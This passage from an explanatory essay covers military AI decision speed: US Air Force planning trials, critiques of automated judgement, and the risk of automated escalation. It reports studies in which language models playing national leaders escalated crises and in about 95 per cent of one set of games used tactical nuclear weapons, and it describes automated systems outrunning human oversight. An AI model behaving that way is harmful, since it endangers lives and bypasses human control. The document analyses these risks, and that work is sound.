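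A weapon's hardware is clearer evidence of human control than an article. The later V2U had no modem, so nobody could recall it by radio, whatever Russian officers write about human control. For headquarters software, the equivalent evidence would be records of how often officers reject the machine's proposals and how long they take to do it, but none of the three armed forces publishes these records.

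## Does deciding faster win wars, or start them?

American, Chinese and Russian military writers all assume that the side that completes its OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) sooner has an advantage. Software can now draft battle plans many times faster than people can, but planning is only one part of the loop, so a force with such software does not fight many times faster. If both sides automate their reactions, a small clash can grow before anyone has time to stop it.

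### The US Air Force's planning trials

The best public evidence on planning speed comes from three trials that the US Air Force ran in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each tested one part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* (Edwards, 2025) describes the first trial, in which crews had to recognise what needed action. The Air Force claimed that software made crews seven times faster at this without adding mistakes.

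In the second trial, in July 2025, crews had to choose the best weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Developers from six companies and one military team watched crews work unaided, built tools for them, and compared results with and without the tools. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, so an officer would have to trust the software's ranking.

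Accounts of the plans' quality differ. The department says the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors, such as picking the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, take an expert to notice.

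The size of the speed gain is also unclear, because two reports from the same conference give different figures. Breaking Defense reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds, which makes the software about 400 times faster per plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that software produced one plan in 10 seconds and a person took 16 minutes, which makes the software 96 times faster.

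The third trial, in September 2025, involved planning complete courses of action, such as attacking a distant target or moving aircraft from one base to another. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that software produced plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

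A success rate of 48 per cent looks very low for professionals, but the experiment's design explains some of it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the organisers had deliberately set unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One relatively junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data.

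People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot parts of it. But the company with the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its program could use them. The Air Force also compared the best tool with people in general, and the published figures do not include the weaker tools' results.

Organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

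The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026, and this time its account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no speed figures. It quotes Ohlund as saying that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". He wants to give crews ambiguous problems in which they have to weigh one loss against another. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the trial.

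### A Chinese claim of 48 seconds

Chinese researchers have claimed even larger gains. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on a DeepSeek language model. The team said the system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take a conventional planning staff 48 hours.

The 48-hour figure for human staff is hard to believe, because getting through 10,000 scenarios in that time would leave about 17 seconds for each, barely enough to read one. The researchers probably estimated it rather than timing real officers. The claim also omits how many of the assessments were right, so it is much weaker evidence than the American trials.

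### One fast step in a slow cycle

An invented example shows what faster planning does for a whole force. Suppose an air force takes 180 minutes to attack a mobile missile launcher and check the result:

- finding the launcher and confirming what it is: 40 minutes
- planning the attack: 60 minutes
- arming the aircraft and flying to the target: 50 minutes
- assessing the damage: 30 minutes

Software then cuts planning from 60 minutes to one. The whole cycle drops from 180 minutes to 121, so it is only about 1.5 times faster. Removing planning altogether would save only one more minute. The steps left unchanged limit the gain from speeding up any one step, an effect computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

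The gain is smaller still if software takes over only part of the planning. Suppose writing courses of action takes 19 of the 60 minutes and software does it in one. The cycle then takes 162 minutes, which is about 11 per cent faster. To halve the original cycle, the air force would need to cut planning to a minute and save another 31 minutes elsewhere, perhaps by using more sensors or bases closer to the target.

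Speeding up an attack by a factor of 1.5 can still decide whether it succeeds. If the launcher drives away two hours after the search begins, bombs delivered by the old process arrive half an hour too late (40 + 60 + 50 = 150 minutes). With the new process they arrive after 91 minutes, so the commander could spend 20 minutes checking the software's plan and still hit the launcher.

Software helps most where the decision takes up most of the cycle. The main limit on the imaginary warship's defence against 40 missiles was the five seconds a human took to approve each shot. But when an armoured division moves, roads, bridges and fuel take up most of the time.

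### Data and judgement

Some critics object to the premise itself. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treat AI as a way to make prediction easier. A prediction is useful only if it is based on good data and the person using it knows what they want. Data and judgement therefore become more valuable as prediction gets easier.

For example, an army may have years of records on how quickly its lorries wear out, and nobody disputes that it wants enough spare parts, so software can safely order them. It is harder to decide whether to destroy a bridge that the enemy is using when civilians need it to escape and the army may want to cross it next week. A program can predict how many bombs it would take, but someone has to decide how much each of these uses of the bridge matters.

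Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack data and exploit unclear aims, so they forecast wars full of uncertainty and friction inside organisations rather than quick victories by robots. The third DASH trial fits their argument, because the best tool did well after people had spent time preparing its data.

In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that machine learning works by induction, generalising from many past cases, while command requires abduction, finding the best explanation for a few clues. For example, an enemy whose radios suddenly go silent may be retreating, preparing to attack or having technical trouble. Hunter and Bowen think more data and computing power cannot turn induction into abduction.

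This argument has held up less well than Goldfarb and Lindsay's. Recent language models can suggest several explanations for an unfamiliar event and say what evidence would distinguish them, which looks a lot like abduction. Nobody has publicly shown that they can do it reliably against an enemy who is trying to fool them. But Hunter and Bowen said that AI could not do abduction even in principle, so even partial success counts against their argument.

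Gallitelli (2025), an Italian army major, examines COA-GPT, an experimental planner built on a language model, in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*. He accepts that such tools can speed up operations and reduce a staff's workload, but he warns against relying on what they can count. In the Vietnam War, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which rose without bringing victory closer. A planning program designed to maximize that number would lead a staff to repeat the mistake faster.

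Michael Raska argues the other side in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025). He expects that within two decades AI will run some decision loops almost instantly, using rules that people set in advance. His main example is intercepting hypersonic missiles, where a human decision would come too late.

Goldfarb and Lindsay could accept that example, because radar provides fairly good data on an incoming missile and the aim is obvious. How much of war resembles missile defence remains in dispute. Raska himself says mistakes and a lack of agreed limits could lead to escalation.

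Recent wars suggest that faster decisions help win battles but often do not settle the war. Russian artillery software cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes, yet the front remained deadlocked, partly because Ukraine has similar tools. In 2003 the US-led coalition reached Baghdad in about three weeks, but American troops stayed in Iraq until the end of 2011.

### When two programs react to each other

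In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that a textbook about flies was on sale on Amazon for millions of dollars. Two booksellers were using software to set their prices. One program set its price just below the other seller's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. The price of the more expensive copy passed $23 million before a person noticed and corrected it.

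Both programs were working properly, each following a rule that suited its owner. The trouble came from the combination of the two rules, which neither owner had tested. Two armed forces could have the same problem, because each keeps its rules secret from the other.

Suppose countries A and B have drones and warships patrolling a strait. Both have programmed their systems to respond to any hostile act with one that is a step more serious, and each response takes two seconds. A fault makes one of A's drones aim its targeting radar at one of B's drones.

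1. After two seconds, B's drone jams the radar.
2. After four, A's drone shoots it down.
3. After six, B's shore battery fires at one of A's ships.
4. After eight, A launches missiles at B's airbase.

An officer who needs 30 seconds to understand the first alarm will understand it 22 seconds too late to prevent the last step. Both sides may also believe they were only defending themselves.

More cautious rules would slow escalation but might not stop it. Suppose each system only matches what the other side does, but one time in 20 mistakes an act for one a step more serious. The two sides would then escalate one step every 20 responses on average, so four steps would take about 80 responses, or 160 seconds at two seconds each. That would give the officers a poor chance of intervening in time.

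Stock exchanges have dealt with a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices down sharply within minutes. An exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Scharre uses this "flash crash" as a warning of a possible "flash war".

Nobody can impose a pause on two navies the way an exchange can on all its traders. Each navy could require an officer's approval before its systems fire on a crewed ship. In the example, the sequence would stop at the third step if B had this rule. But B would risk losing its battery if A had no such rule and fired first.

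### RAND's wargame

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND explored this problem in a wargame, which they describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future crisis in East Asia involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea, all of which had autonomous systems. Players could decide how much freedom to give their machines.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. Players also changed the machines' settings to signal resolve. Giving weapons more freedom reduces their owner's ability to back down, which can make a threat more convincing but also makes it dangerous.

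Wong and colleagues think machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A captain who sees an enemy ship turn away may take it as an offer to stop, while a program built only to find targets may rate the ship as easier to hit.

This was a single game in which people played the countries. No real military AI took part, so the results depend on what the players and organisers believed such systems would do. The game shows one way escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

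### Language models as national leaders

In a later study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 turns. In each game, the same model played all eight nations, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from sending messages to using nuclear weapons.

The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: calm, an invasion and a cyber attack. All five escalated at times, sometimes without warning and even from the calm start. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual safety training.

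All these models are now obsolete. Another language model generated the consequences of each turn, so the simulated leaders and the world they acted in came from similar training texts. If those texts contain more crises that ended in war than crises that ended without it, both could be biased toward war.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of AI models with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The choices were broadly similar, but the models differed significantly from the experts on individual actions and could be more aggressive. So a model that mostly agrees with an officer may still disagree on a decision that could start a war.

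In a 2025 benchmark by CSIS, some AI models recommended escalation more often than others when given the same foreign-policy problems. An armed force that switches supplier could therefore change the advice its officers get without changing its doctrine.

The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in about 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent.

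Payne found that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached. Testing a military model only without deadlines could therefore mislead people about how it would behave in a crisis.

Payne did not run the same games with human leaders, so the 95 per cent figure does not show that the models are more warlike than people. The rules offered nuclear strikes as ordinary moves, and nobody actually died. The models may also have treated the simulated crisis as a game to win.

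None of the three countries is known to let a language model decide whether to use force. A more likely danger is that a tired officer accepts a model's advice without thinking it through. The games played entirely by models cannot test for this because no officers take part. Testing it would require giving the same crisis to officers with and without an AI adviser and comparing what they did.

### Fewer deaths and a lower threshold

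The PLA scholar Pang Hongliang thinks robotic war would lower the threshold for using force, because leaders would risk fewer of their own soldiers. But he also thinks it would make escalation easier to control. The loss of a robot causes less anger at home than the death of a crew, so a government has more room to hold back.

There is some evidence for both effects. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off. He said that an estimated 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If Iran had killed a crew, he would have found it much harder to call off the strike.

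Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested the idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave groups of players similar crises, some involving drones and others crewed aircraft. Players were more willing to send drones on risky missions and retaliated less when the other side shot one down. These results closely fit Pang's view.

But people controlled those drones. Pang's argument is about casualties, whereas the danger in RAND's game came from who made the decisions. Replacing a crewed aircraft with a remotely piloted one keeps the crew out of danger and still leaves a person able to hold fire. If software chooses when to shoot, there may be no person in that position.

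The restraint also lasts only while robots are the only losses. In the hypothetical clash in the strait, the shooting spread from a drone to a crewed ship in two seconds. The total danger can still grow if leaders start more fights because each seems safe. Suppose one in 20 crises between crewed forces leads to war, but only one in 50 between robots. If robots make crises four times as common, 100 crises become 400 and the expected number of wars rises from five to eight.

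### Human control of nuclear weapons

Chinese and Russian writers disagree about how AI affects nuclear deterrence. Jia and Wang expect AI to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting nuclear stability, while many Russian writers fear a disarming strike. The Chinese, Russian and US governments all say that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. They did not define human control or set up any way of checking it, and the statement is not a treaty.

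It also covers only the decision, which a president might base on a warning from software. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. If AI had filtered the data and given him a summary rated as high confidence, he might have had less reason to doubt it.

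In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" covers early warning and intelligence, which the Lima statement leaves out.

Russia does not seem to have made a comparable promise, either alone or with another nuclear power. Its commanders say people control launches, but outsiders cannot check how Perimeter works.

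### The US-China AI dialogue

The Lima statement did not lead to regular talks on military AI. An unexpected opening came in September 2026, when Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and set up a formal dialogue.

Washington calls its AI talks with Beijing the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) otherwise match closely. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting in or by November, and a channel for reporting AI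 incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions weapons.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to use their next meeting, in Shenzhen the following week, to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two sides had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

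The United States and China have to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident before their planned channel for reporting them can work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report incidents. He thinks a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent that breaks into another country's computers. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command.

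Such a channel would be too slow to stop the eight-second exchange in the strait. It could help in the next few hours, when one government has to convince the other that the first shot was an accident, but only if the other government answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be about as much as the relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to keep secrets. Triolo also expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

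Trump and Xi went further in November and discussed autonomous weapons, according to the American account. But neither government seems to have published a joint text on the subject, a threshold for reporting incidents or a date for the channel to open.
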